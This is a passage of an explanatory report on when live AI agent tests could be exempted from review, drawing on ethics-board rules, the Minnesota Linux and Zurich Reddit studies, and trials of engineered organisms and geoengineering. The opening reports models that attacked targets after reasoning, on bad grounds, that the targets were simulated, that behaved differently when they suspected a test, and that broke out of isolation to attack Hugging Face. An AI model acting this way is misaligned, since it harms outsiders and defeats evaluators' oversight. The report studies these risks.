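The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on.

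Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that helped it finish its tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, since they lacked information about the training. Whatever the cause, someone monitoring the test might read that the target was simulated and see nothing wrong.

These findings also make it harder to use a simulation as proof that a live test will be safe. Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked partly for that reason, in which case AISI's figure overstates what it would do on the real internet. A simulation can also understate the risk. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this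 possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognising a test, and the researchers can't tell how much of the difference each explains.

Even so, they recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Models have mistaken real places for simulations, so a model's belief that it was in a simulation excuses bad behaviour only to the extent that the model can tell the two apart. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion when the model seems to have guessed the purpose of the test.

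### How much was the set-up to blame?

It would be unfair to blame only the models, because AISI's faulty prompts, missing instructions and open connection all contributed. A human contractor given an impossible task, a full set of attack tools and no clear limits might also do something regrettable. The later simulations deliberately recreated similar conditions, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their results apply outside hacking challenges.

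Many AI systems are also no hazard of this kind. For example, a museum's chatbot might answer visitors' questions about opening hours and tickets, have no tools, and be able to send text only to the person typing. It could get a ticket price wrong or be rude to a visitor, but it could not open a GitHub account, however determined or deceptive the underlying model might be in another setting. This chatbot is much closer to the thermometer. A reviewer can judge most of its risks from the plan, so requiring the organisers to investigate the model's behaviour in hacking contests would waste time.

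The harm in the simulations depended on both the system and the setting. Models given the same scenarios attacked at rates from 0% to 60%. Improving either the system or the setting could have prevented most of the harm.

Organisers can usually control the setting more easily than the model. They can't retrain a model they rent, but they can disconnect a machine or remove an email account. AISI (2026) similarly concludes from the October analysis that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A closed setting makes a capable agent less dangerous but does not make it harmless, because isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

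The table below separates system hazard from exposure. System hazard is how much harm the configured system could do by finding routes its operators did not plan, and how readily it looks for those routes. Exposure is how easily the system can reach outsiders from where it runs. Most tests fall between the extremes, and a single new tool can raise both factors.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
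|---|---|---|
| **Low system hazard** | A chatbot without tools discusses urban planning with volunteers who know what it is. The plan describes most of the risk, so an exemption based on it could work. | AI accounts argue with unsuspecting Reddit users, as the experimenters intended. The plan reveals the problem, and an ethics review could catch it. |
| **High system hazard** | GPT-6 Astra attacks the Zero Energy network with the internet off. Safety depends on the isolation, so somebody has to check that it works. | Mythos 5 attempts AISI's hacking challenge with open internet access and no filters. A plan that names only simulated targets says little about the risk to outsiders. |

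## How do ethics boards exempt low-risk studies, and where has that gone wrong?

Ethics boards routinely exempt low-risk studies, so their rules are the most obvious model for exempting AI tests. The deception in the Reddit experiment was part of the plan, so an ethics board could have spotted it in advance. A committee at the University of Zurich did examine the project and had doubts about it, but the researchers went ahead. A few years earlier, the University of Minnesota's board had considered a study that deceived Linux developers and decided that it wasn't human research.

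### Four questions in the Common Rule

The US Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46) covers research that federal departments conduct, support or choose to regulate. It usually doesn't cover an AI company that tests agents at its own expense. Four questions determine how much review a covered study gets.

The first question is whether the activity is research. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university that tests agents to publish the results is probably doing research, but a start-up that tests an agent only to improve its own product may not be. The definition also excludes journalism, public health surveillance and authorised national security operations.

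The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes changing a subject's environment for research purposes. But the words "about whom" can exclude people whom a study affects without gathering information about them.

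Universities differ in how broadly they read this definition. Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions* reads it broadly, treating research that obtains data by interacting with a person as human-subjects research even if the data are neither private nor identifiable.

A study with human subjects may still fit one of eight exempt categories. These include research on ordinary teaching methods, many surveys and interviews, taste tests of wholesome food, and several uses of existing data. Everything the study does with human subjects must fall within the listed categories, so being low-risk is not enough to qualify. Some categories also require a limited board review of the researchers' privacy protections. Unusually, the category for studies of federal benefit programmes requires the agency to put the project on a public list before it starts.

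The category closest to a "negligible impact" exemption covers benign behavioural interventions. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The investigator must have no reason to think subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions, and deciding how to split a small amount of cash with someone else. According to SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), recommendations from the committee that advises HHS on research ethics, the exemption is for research in which board review would probably add little protection.

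Even this exemption requires subjects to be adults who consent in advance to the intervention and the collection of information. The EU AI Act similarly requires participants in high-risk tests to consent in advance. Researchers can deceive subjects only if the subjects have agreed beforehand that they may be misled or kept unaware of the study's purpose. An experiment on people who don't know they are in one therefore can't qualify, even if it is harmless.

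A study that fits no exempt category needs a review, which can be expedited if the study poses no more than minimal risk and appears on a list that HHS publishes. Risk is minimal if the probability and magnitude of the anticipated harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. In an expedited review, the board's chair or an experienced member can approve the study or require changes but can't reject it.

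"Daily life" is an awkward standard for research on the internet. People who maintain open-source software regularly receive bad code from strangers, and Reddit users regularly argue with people who lie about who they are. A researcher could add to either problem and claim that the risk was no greater than usual.

### Who decides, and what they may consider

The Common Rule is fairly strict about who reviews a study, but much less strict about how a study is judged to need review. A board must have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution, and members may not take part in reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. But the rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. Nor does it require researchers to ask anybody whether their project involves human subjects, so a team that is sure it doesn't may never contact the board.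 Federal agency heads have the final say on whether the rule covers an activity, but they can hardly make that decision about projects they don't know about.

When a board does review a study, it compares the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. For instance, a board reviewing a study of persuasive chatbots shouldn't count the risk that a propagandist will later copy the method.

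This instruction wouldn't stop a board from considering damage that an agent does to a stranger's server during a test, because that damage results directly from the test, not from applying its findings. The approval criteria are a bigger obstacle because they refer only to risks to subjects. The rule does require procedures for reporting unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", which would include outsiders, but those reports come only after the study has begun.

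### How an agent test gets through

Suppose a federally funded laboratory in the United States ran something like the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, and its agent emailed the maintainers of a software project and offered them malicious code. The laboratory could plausibly answer the four questions like this:

| Question | The laboratory's answer | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes, because it plans to publish the results | Nobody yet, though a private product test might stop here |
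| Does it involve human subjects? | No, because it is studying the agent | The maintainers and everyone who uses their software |
| Is it in an exempt category? | The question doesn't arise | |
| Does it pose more than minimal risk? | The question doesn't arise, and maintainers get unwanted emails and faulty code anyway | Users who might install the code |

The second answer is open to challenge. The agent's emails are a form of communication, and the laboratory would probably read the maintainers' replies when it analysed the run. On Lehigh's reading, those replies could make the maintainers human subjects. The benign-intervention exemption wouldn't apply, because nobody asked them beforehand. But the board could still waive consent, which the Common Rule allows for some minimal-risk research that would be impracticable otherwise. So even a fairly demanding board could approve a test, provided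 it accepted the comparison with daily life.

The software's users have even less protection. The laboratory doesn't communicate with them or collect information about them, so they seem unlikely to count as subjects, even though the malicious code might do them far more harm than an email does to a maintainer.

The definition can also cover a safer test and miss a riskier one. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that designed psychology experiments and collected data online from 288 people, who did visual memory and mental rotation tasks. They were clearly subjects, because the system recorded their performance. If the system had emailed 288 strangers to test how well it could get a reply, its developers could have argued that they were studying only the system.

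Exemptions are also difficult to apply to systems that can plan their own research. The one that Wehr and colleagues built can interpret its results, decide on follow-up experiments, and go from hypothesis to manuscript without human input. A board normally decides whether a particular plan is exempt. If the system can write the next plan, somebody has to check whether that decision still applies, even if the model and its tools haven't changed.

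### Faulty patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an outsider could get vulnerable code into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent its maintainers patches that looked like small improvements but would have introduced flaws, and called them "hypocrite commits".

Sources differ slightly on the number of patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four, one of them valid, sent between 9 and 21 August. The university says reviewers stopped all four. The advisory board, which represents kernel developers, listed five sent under false identities from 4 August onwards, as quoted in a mailing-list reply from Metztli Information Technology (2021).

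In *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the researchers said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches. They said they had wanted to make Linux more secure, but now understood that it was hurtful to study the community without its knowledge and to waste its time.

TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* reports the researchers' claim that the university's ethics board had found that their study was not human research. In clarifications from December 2020, the researchers said that they were studying the patching process rather than individual behaviour, and that they collected no personal information. They also admitted that they hadn't applied to the board at the start because they didn't think the rules covered their study. They applied only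 after people who had seen the paper's abstract raised concerns. By then they had already sent the patches, so the board could no longer prevent that.

The board's decision is defensible on the wording of the Common Rule, but the researchers' letter makes it look doubtful. They declined to publish the three incorrect patches immediately because that would identify the maintainers who had responded to the patches, and said they were seeking those maintainers' consent. If the responses were sensitive enough to require consent, there was at least a reasonable case for treating the maintainers as human subjects before the study began.

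The researchers also described the board's letter as an exemption, although a study without human subjects falls outside the rules entirely. The difference matters because this study deceived people who had not agreed to take part, so it would have had difficulty qualifying as exempt.

Kernel developers reacted in April 2021, after the same group, working on another project, submitted patches that the developers considered poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable versions of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the department's leaders learned the details of the research on 21 April, suspended it that day and promised to investigate how it had been approved.

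Developers then had to work out which of the university's other contributions they could trust. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they re-reviewed 435 changes, and TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers were involved. The university maintains that its earlier patches were all submitted in good faith. If that is right, developers spent much of this work checking for deception in patches that contained none.

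Attributing all of that effort to the original experiment would be a little unfair, since the later patches and the community's own caution contributed. But once a contributor has lied about some patches, distrusting the rest is a predictable response. A forecast that no vulnerable code would reach users would have been correct but would have missed almost all of the study's actual impact.

The authors withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted. The conference announced in its 2021 slides an ethical review board for the following year and clearer expectations for human-subjects research (IEEE S&P, 2021). According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practice.

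Security researchers had faced a similar problem before. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, mention the Minnesota study alongside Encore, a 2015 project that measured internet censorship. When people visited ordinary websites, Encore made their browsers try to load pages that their governments might block, usually without the visitors' knowledge. This raised concerns that users living under repressive governments could appear to be looking for banned material. The ethics boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton had declined to review the project as human-subjects research because it measured networks and didn't collect personally identifying information.

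A board that found no human subjects in the Linux study would have even less reason to find any in AISI's hacking challenge, because nobody had planned to contact the maintainers.

### AI accounts on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment ran on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Users of this subreddit post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. For some of these, the researchers used one language model to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and another to tailor the argument to that profile. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

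The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Yet the forum's moderators found AI accounts claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers evidently didn't count a false identity as a harm. Human approval in general has this weakness, because approvers only catch what they regard as a problem.

An ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned the researchers that this part of the project was exceptionally challenging and recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Complying with the rules would have ruled out the experiment in this form, because the forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments.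 But the committee's recommendations weren't legally binding.

The study also changed after the committee saw it. The moderators say the researchers had described arguments based on values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. A binding decision on the original plan would therefore not have been enough unless the researchers also had to report changes.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. Before telling their users on 26 April, the moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study produced important insights and risks such as trauma were minimal. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and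 legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said that its committee would apply a stricter review in future and would coordinate with online communities before similar experiments.

The moderators' main complaint was that the researchers had manipulated people without consent, in a forum meant for conversations between humans. The university may have been right that few users, if any, suffered lasting harm, but the two sides could have agreed on the psychological risk and still disagreed about whether the study was acceptable.

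The Common Rule didn't apply in Switzerland, but the Reddit users would probably have counted as subjects under it, since the researchers were studying how they responded. The study would not have qualified as a benign behavioural intervention. A US board would have had to decide whether to waive consent, and its decision is hard to predict.

The Zurich and Minnesota studies became famous because people found out about them and objected. Boards handle many studies that draw no complaints, so these two cases don't show that exemptions or light reviews usually fail. They do show two separate problems. Minnesota's board was asked too late and used a definition that left out the maintainers, while Zurich's committee noticed important problems but couldn't enforce its advice.

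### Medical devices that pose no significant risk

The US rules for testing medical devices (21 CFR Part 812) subject claims of low risk to more scrutiny. A device counts as significant-risk if it could pose a serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare, as many implants and life-support devices do. Before testing such a device on people, the sponsor (usually the manufacturer) has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration as well as an ethics board.

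A sponsor that thinks its device doesn't pose a significant risk can explain its reasons to the ethics board. If the board agrees about the risk and approves the study, the study can start without an application to the FDA. If the board decides that the risk is significant, the sponsor can't begin without going through the FDA, and must report the board's decision to the agency within five working days. The reporting requirement makes it harder for a sponsor to approach one board after another until one agrees. The FDA can also overrule a board that accepted the sponsor's claim.

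Under the simpler route, the sponsor must still label the device as investigational, monitor the study, keep certain records, and report unexpected serious effects. Investigators normally have to obtain informed consent, and the sponsor can't promote the device as safe or effective for the use it is testing. If the sponsor has misjudged the risk, it should therefore at least have records of what happened and a board to report to.

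Under FDA guidance, boards should assess a device as the study will use it, rather than the device alone. The guidance lists daily-wear contact lenses as non-significant risk but overnight-wear lenses as significant risk. A similar approach would suit AI, because a model's risk also depends on the tools it can use.

The device rules have two weaknesses as a model for live tests. They define significant risk by what could happen to the subject, which makes sense for a contact lens but would miss most of the harm an agent could do to outsiders. The FDA also doesn't normally hear about a study when the board accepts the sponsor's claim, so it can overrule the board only if somebody brings the study to its attention. An AI regulator with the same power would need a register or some other way to learn which tests were using the exemption.

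An ethics board might also lack the expertise to judge what an AI agent could reach. The Common Rule partly addresses this problem by letting boards invite nonvoting specialists. Whoever reviewed AI tests would probably need a security engineer much more often than a typical university board does.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has tried to fill the gap left by reviews that focus on research subjects. It began with a large grant programme for AI research. Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or more detail. The programme doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the review.

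This gives the panel some of the leverage that Zurich's committee lacked. It also means the review happens while the design is still easy to change. Minnesota's researchers approached their board only after they had run the experiment.

In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, published an evaluation of its first year. All the researchers they surveyed were willing to submit future projects (95% confidence interval: 87% to 100%), and 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of affected people in the research, possible misuse of the results, and whether datasets represented people adequately.

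These results suggest that researchers can tolerate this kind of review, and that it changes some projects. They are weaker evidence that it prevents harm. The sample was small, the researchers were reporting on a process that controlled their funding, and the evaluation didn't compare them with similar researchers who hadn't gone through it. The 42% who didn't report an influence might have had harmless projects or treated the statement as a formality.

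The panel's most common concerns were mostly about what a technology might do to society after the research. Reviewers of an agent test need to ask more immediate questions, such as which accounts the agent will have and whether it can publish software. A panel of social scientists and philosophers might not think to ask them unless the form included them. The review also depends on grants, so it wouldn't cover a company that pays for its own tests.

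### Answering "not applicable"

Academic conferences provide another check, but only after the experiment. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with each paper. One question covers whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks to them, and whether they obtained approval from an ethics board or an equivalent body. Researchers can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

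Researchers can often truthfully mark ethics review "not applicable" in a paper about an AI agent. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a benchmark of 90 problems in which agents have to diagnose and repair faults in cloud software. The researchers deliberately break parts of the system, and the agents can then run commands that change it. The paper calls this environment "live" because the software is really running, but the applications and their user traffic exist only for the test. There are no human participants to protect, and the agents' mistakes should affect only the benchmark.

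Researchers could give the same answer if they let those agents access a real company's servers. A bad repair could cut off thousands of customers, but the customers might not count as participants because the researchers would be measuring the agents' repairs. NeurIPS also asks about a paper's broader social impact and about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Those questions mostly concern what other people might do with the work, so researchers could answer them all accurately without disclosing that their agents had disrupted someone else's service.

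## How have small field trials of engineered organisms and climate techniques been exempted?

Outdoor trials of engineered organisms and climate techniques usually have no human subjects, so the rules for them mainly protect people and places outside the trial. These rules are therefore a closer precedent for live tests of AI than ethics review is. Since 1993, US regulators have let many trials of engineered plants go ahead without a full permit. Most of these trials seem to have caused no trouble, but some plants escaped. Climate researchers have proposed exempting experiments with almost no physical effect, but opponents have stopped experiments that would easily have qualified for such an exemption.

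### The frost bacteria

In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, removed a gene from a common bacterium that helps ice form on leaves. They hoped spraying the altered bacteria on potato plants would crowd out the unaltered bacteria and reduce frost damage. The university received federal money for this kind of research, so it needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines exempt many laboratory experiments but had banned outdoor releases until 1978.

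The NIH approved the experiment in 1983. *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* (Kimball, 1985) quotes the only sentence in the review committee's minutes about the bacteria spreading. The committee accepted that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but thought the numbers would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. The NIH director then declared there was no significant risk, and provided no further documentation.

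The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued along with other opponents. In the appeal ruling, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit explained that US environmental law required a federal agency to write a full impact statement for any major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency thought the effects would be insignificant, it could instead write a short public assessment with enough evidence to support that conclusion. It could skip the assessment only for a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions it had exempted in advance.

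The NIH had simply asserted that the risk was insignificant. The court blocked the Berkeley experiment until the agency wrote a proper assessment, but lifted a lower court's ban on approving any other releases. It quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", and wanted evidence that this one was safe, though it didn't find that the bacteria were dangerous.

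The researchers had argued that similar bacteria already existed in nature. According to Kimball, the court rejected this argument because the experiment was based on the assumption that the altered bacteria would be more stable and competitive than the existing forms. An AI company could easily contradict itself in the same way by claiming that a new agent is worth testing because it can do much more than the last one, but needs no review because the two are similar.

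A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, followed a different process to test similar bacteria, which required permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA normally presumes that a pesticide test on up to 10 acres of land doesn't need a permit, but in 1984 it began to require advance notice of small tests of engineered microbes, because a microbe can multiply and leave the plot. The company gave notice that November, and the EPA told it to apply for a permit.

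The EPA (1985) approved a test on 0.2 acres of strawberries, surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil, and gave much fuller reasons than the NIH had. The company's data showed that few of the altered bacteria would drift away and that the natural bacteria on nearby plants would greatly outnumber them. They also showed that the altered strains didn't cause plant disease and would have no competitive advantage outside the plot. The company planned to spray as the plants began to blossom, so that the altered bacteria could settle before the natural ones arrived. The permit required monitoring inside and outside the plot for at least a year, and an EPA observer attended the spraying.

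Opponents sued again, but in March 1986 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*. Local politics caused more delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that the company hadn't consulted officials in Monterey County, where it first planned the test, and that residents persuaded the county to block it. The EPA also fined the company $13,000 for an unauthorised outdoor test at its laboratory.

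The company finally sprayed its strawberries in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987. The night before, vandals had uprooted about 2,000 of the 2,400 plants, and staff replanted them. The spraying took less than 15 minutes. Berkeley's potato trial began a few days later on a one-acre plot with a 50-foot buffer.

Neither trial is known to have caused any harm, so the NIH's prediction was probably right, even though its evidence was inadequate. But both trials used bacteria that seemed unlikely to outcompete their natural relatives, so we can learn little from them about organisms that spread well.

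### From permits to notifications

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, began regulating engineered plants in 1987. At first, developers needed a permit for every field trial. In 1993, APHIS introduced a simpler procedure, called notification, for six familiar crops, and in 1997 extended it to most plants.

APHIS describes notifications as a streamlined alternative to permits for plants that meet certain criteria, such as not being a noxious weed and not producing a drug. The developer tells APHIS about the trial and promises to meet general standards, such as leaving no engineered plants behind. APHIS has 30 days to accept or refuse. A permit can set specific precautions, such as the distance to the nearest crop, whereas a notification largely lets the developer decide how to meet the standards.

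With a notification, the regulator at least knows that a trial is happening, but this helps only if the regulator uses the information. High Country News reports that a 2005 government audit found that APHIS was not tracking where trials took place or reviewing companies' plans for containing their plants.

In 2020, APHIS adopted a new rule that abolished notifications and created outright exemptions. A plant could qualify if conventional breeding could in principle have produced its genetic change, such as a single deletion in its DNA. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant qualified, and could ask APHIS to confirm this.

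On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California annulled the rule. According to the National Law Review, it did so partly because APHIS had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for plants that resemble conventional ones. The court did not rule that any particular plant was dangerous. As in the frost bacteria case, the agency had not adequately justified its belief that the risk was low, but this time the belief concerned a whole class of plants.

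The ruling did not apply retroactively, partly because developers had already obtained exemptions for at least 99 plants. APHIS (2025) confirms that decisions it made under the 2020 rule before the ruling remain valid. Annulling a bad exemption therefore doesn't necessarily end permission for the tests or products it already allowed.

The pre-2020 rules now apply again. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted permits on 8 January 2025 and notifications on 7 February. The old rules have their own gap, because they cover engineered plants only if they could be plant pests. This is usually because the developer used DNA from a pest or used a pest to insert the DNA. High Country News counted roughly 60 engineered organisms that escaped regulation because their developers had used other methods, such as a gene gun. A plant in this group needs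 no permit even if it is weedy. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for agents with harmless intended uses.

### Written consent in the European Union

Part B of EU Directive 2001/18 is stricter. It covers releases of genetically modified organisms for any purpose other than selling them, including field trials. The organiser sends the national authority an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan, and the authority has 90 days to respond, excluding time spent waiting for more information or consulting the public. The trial can't begin without written consent, whereas under Article 60 of the AI Act a test is usually treated as approved if the authority doesn't respond.

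The directive requires consent for trials of any size. Article 7 allows simpler procedures, but only if authorities have enough experience with releases of the organism in particular ecosystems. The organism must also meet safety criteria, including that it poses no additional risk under the conditions of the trial. Harmless trials of a plant in Spain might therefore not qualify it for simpler procedures in Finland, where it could have different wild relatives.

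In July 2020, the EU temporarily exempted clinical trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines containing modified organisms from its environmental assessment and consent requirements. Legislators based the exemption mainly on urgency, and sponsors still had to minimise any foreseeable environmental harm.

It is hard to tell whether the EU's approach prevents more escapes than the American one, because the EU has far fewer trials of engineered plants.

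### What got out

Scotts, a lawn-care company, worked with Monsanto to engineer creeping bentgrass for golf courses. The grass could survive the weedkiller Roundup, so groundskeepers could spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. In 2003, farmers were growing 162 hectares of it near Madras, Oregon. The state had chosen a site far from the Willamette Valley, the centre of Oregon's grass-seed industry.

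That August, two windstorms blew seeds out of the control area. Pollen also fertilised ordinary bentgrass up to 21 kilometres (13 miles) away. *Establishment of transgenic herbicide-resistant creeping bentgrass (Agrostis stolonifera L.) in nonagronomic habitats* reports that a later survey outside the control area found nine engineered plants among 20,400 samples, the furthest 3.8 kilometres beyond the boundary. In *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass*, Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017) found that pollen carried the gene to other plants in all four years of their survey. In three of those years, they also found hybrids with another species, redtop.

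The grass also escaped from seed fields in Idaho. In 2010, landowners across the Snake River in Malheur County, Oregon, found it growing in mats in their irrigation ditches, where it trapped sediment and slowed the water. Roundup didn't kill it, and no other weedkiller was approved for use near water. High Country News describes the grass as a nuisance, not the catastrophe some campaigners had predicted. Controlling it reportedly cost $250,000 a year. Scotts paid for much of that work at first, but a 2015 agreement with APHIS allowed the company to stop after three years.

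Scotts paid a penalty in 2004 for failing to report the Oregon escape promptly, and another in 2007 of $500,000, the legal maximum. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* shows that the second settlement also covered bentgrass trials under notifications at sites in 19 states. But the 2004 case concerned permit conditions, so the Oregon fields seem to have gone through the fuller procedure. The escape is therefore weak evidence that the notification procedure in particular was at fault.

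A better explanation is that APHIS approved an organism that was very likely to spread. Bentgrass is a perennial with tiny seeds and wind-borne pollen, and it has wild relatives nearby. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, says she warned APHIS that allowing the seed fields amounted to releasing the grass permanently. In February 2007, a federal court ruled in *International Center for Technology Assessment v. Johanns* that APHIS had excluded bentgrass trials from environmental assessment without properly considering whether an exception to the exclusion applied.

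Escaped wheat went unnoticed for much longer. In 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon found wheat that survived Roundup. Monsanto had tested this type in 16 states between 1998 and 2005 but had never sold it. Japan and South Korea temporarily stopped buying wheat from the Pacific Northwest. APHIS never established how the wheat got into the field, and Monsanto later paid about $2.4 million to settle farmers' claims. In 2014, more engineered wheat turned up at a research centre in Montana where trials had ended in 2003. This time APHIS found the source and sent warning letters to Monsanto and the centre.

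APHIS's list includes many other cases. The table shows four of them, with the later settlement over the rice added:

| Organism | What happened | What the developer paid |
|---|---|---|
| ProdiGene's drug-producing corn, 2002 | Corn left over from a trial grew among soybeans, which went to a grain elevator and mixed with 500,000 bushels of other soybeans | $250,000, plus the cost of destroying the soybeans |
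| Bayer's experimental rice, 2006 | It turned up in commercial long-grain rice, and investigators couldn't find out how | No federal penalty, but about $750 million to settle farmers' claims in 2011 |
| Monsanto's cotton, 2008 | Workers harvested it together with ordinary cotton | $18,690 |
| Monsanto's soybeans, 2014 | Heavy rain washed plants into neighbouring fields and creek beds | $81,200 |

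APHIS introduces the list by stating that no adverse effects were reported in any of these cases. That may be fair for health and the environment, but the escape also cost rice farmers money and led to a $750 million settlement. Federal penalties are also a poor measure of impact, since Bayer paid none.

The list can't show how often plants escape from trials. APHIS has authorised many thousands of trials, so known escapes are probably rare. But a farmer found the Oregon wheat largely by chance, and escaped plants without such an obvious trait might never be noticed.

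### A number for negligible

Researchers who study techniques for cooling the climate, often called geoengineering, have made the most explicit claims of negligible impact. One technique would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most clouds. Another, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea salt into low ocean clouds so that they reflect more sunlight.

In 2010, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on guidance against geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was adequate science to justify it. They made an exception for "small scale scientific research studies" that take place in a controlled setting, are needed to gather specific data, and are thoroughly assessed beforehand for possible environmental effects. The decision doesn't define "small", the guidance isn't legally binding, and the United States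 has never joined the convention.

The exception exempts small studies from the general objection to geoengineering, but they are still subject to review, so an AI company could not correctly cite it as a precedent for skipping a safety review.

Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, tried to define "small" with a number. They describe the 2010 decision as opposing all geoengineering research, overlooking its exception, but they were right that nobody had drawn a clear line between small and large experiments. They proposed two numerical thresholds, both based on radiative forcing, a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and gives off.

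- If an experiment would change the global annual average by more than about 0.01 watts per square metre, scientists would agree not to conduct it and governments would agree not to allow it. This is roughly the level at which a global climate response becomes detectable.
- If the change would be less than about 0.000001 watts per square metre, valuable research could go ahead under modest new requirements.

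The proposal does not address experiments between these two thresholds, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Parson and Keith argue that such experiments would add little scientific value at present, and that rules are most urgently needed for experiments above the upper threshold and below the lower one.

Organisers of even the smallest experiments would still announce their plans and goals in a public registry, publish the results, and follow all the usual environmental and safety rules. Parson and Keith also wanted agreed best-practice rules that would apply everywhere, so that researchers couldn't avoid strict rules by choosing a country with lax ones.

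Their main argument for a low threshold was that geoengineering research can have less effect than activities nobody restricts, such as a single aircraft flight. If the law imposed heavy duties on a harmless experiment only because of its purpose, researchers would have a reason to hide that purpose. But they didn't think self-regulation by scientists was enough, because a privately funded project can avoid peer review. In 2012, for instance, a project funded by a Haida village spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean off British Columbia, apparently without the Canadian authorities' knowledge.

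The lower threshold is less cautious than it looks, because it averages an experiment's effect over the whole planet and a whole year:

global annual average = local change × (area affected ÷ Earth's surface area) × (days ÷ 365)

Suppose an experiment cuts sunlight by 10 watts per square metre, roughly 5% of the average that reaches the ground. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so a one-day experiment would be allowed to cover 0.000001 ÷ 10 × 510 million × 365, or about 18,600 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Wales. The effect on the global climate would be tiny, but people living in the affected area might reasonably want to know about the experiment.

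The paper discloses that Keith also had a personal interest in where the line fell. He was developing his own stratospheric experiment, which Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) mentioned as an example when it publicised the proposal. The ethicist Clive Hamilton complains in *Geoengineering* (2013) that the two portrayed others as extremists to make their own plan look moderate. In his subtitle, he calls for "governance before research".

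### Two harmless tests that stopped

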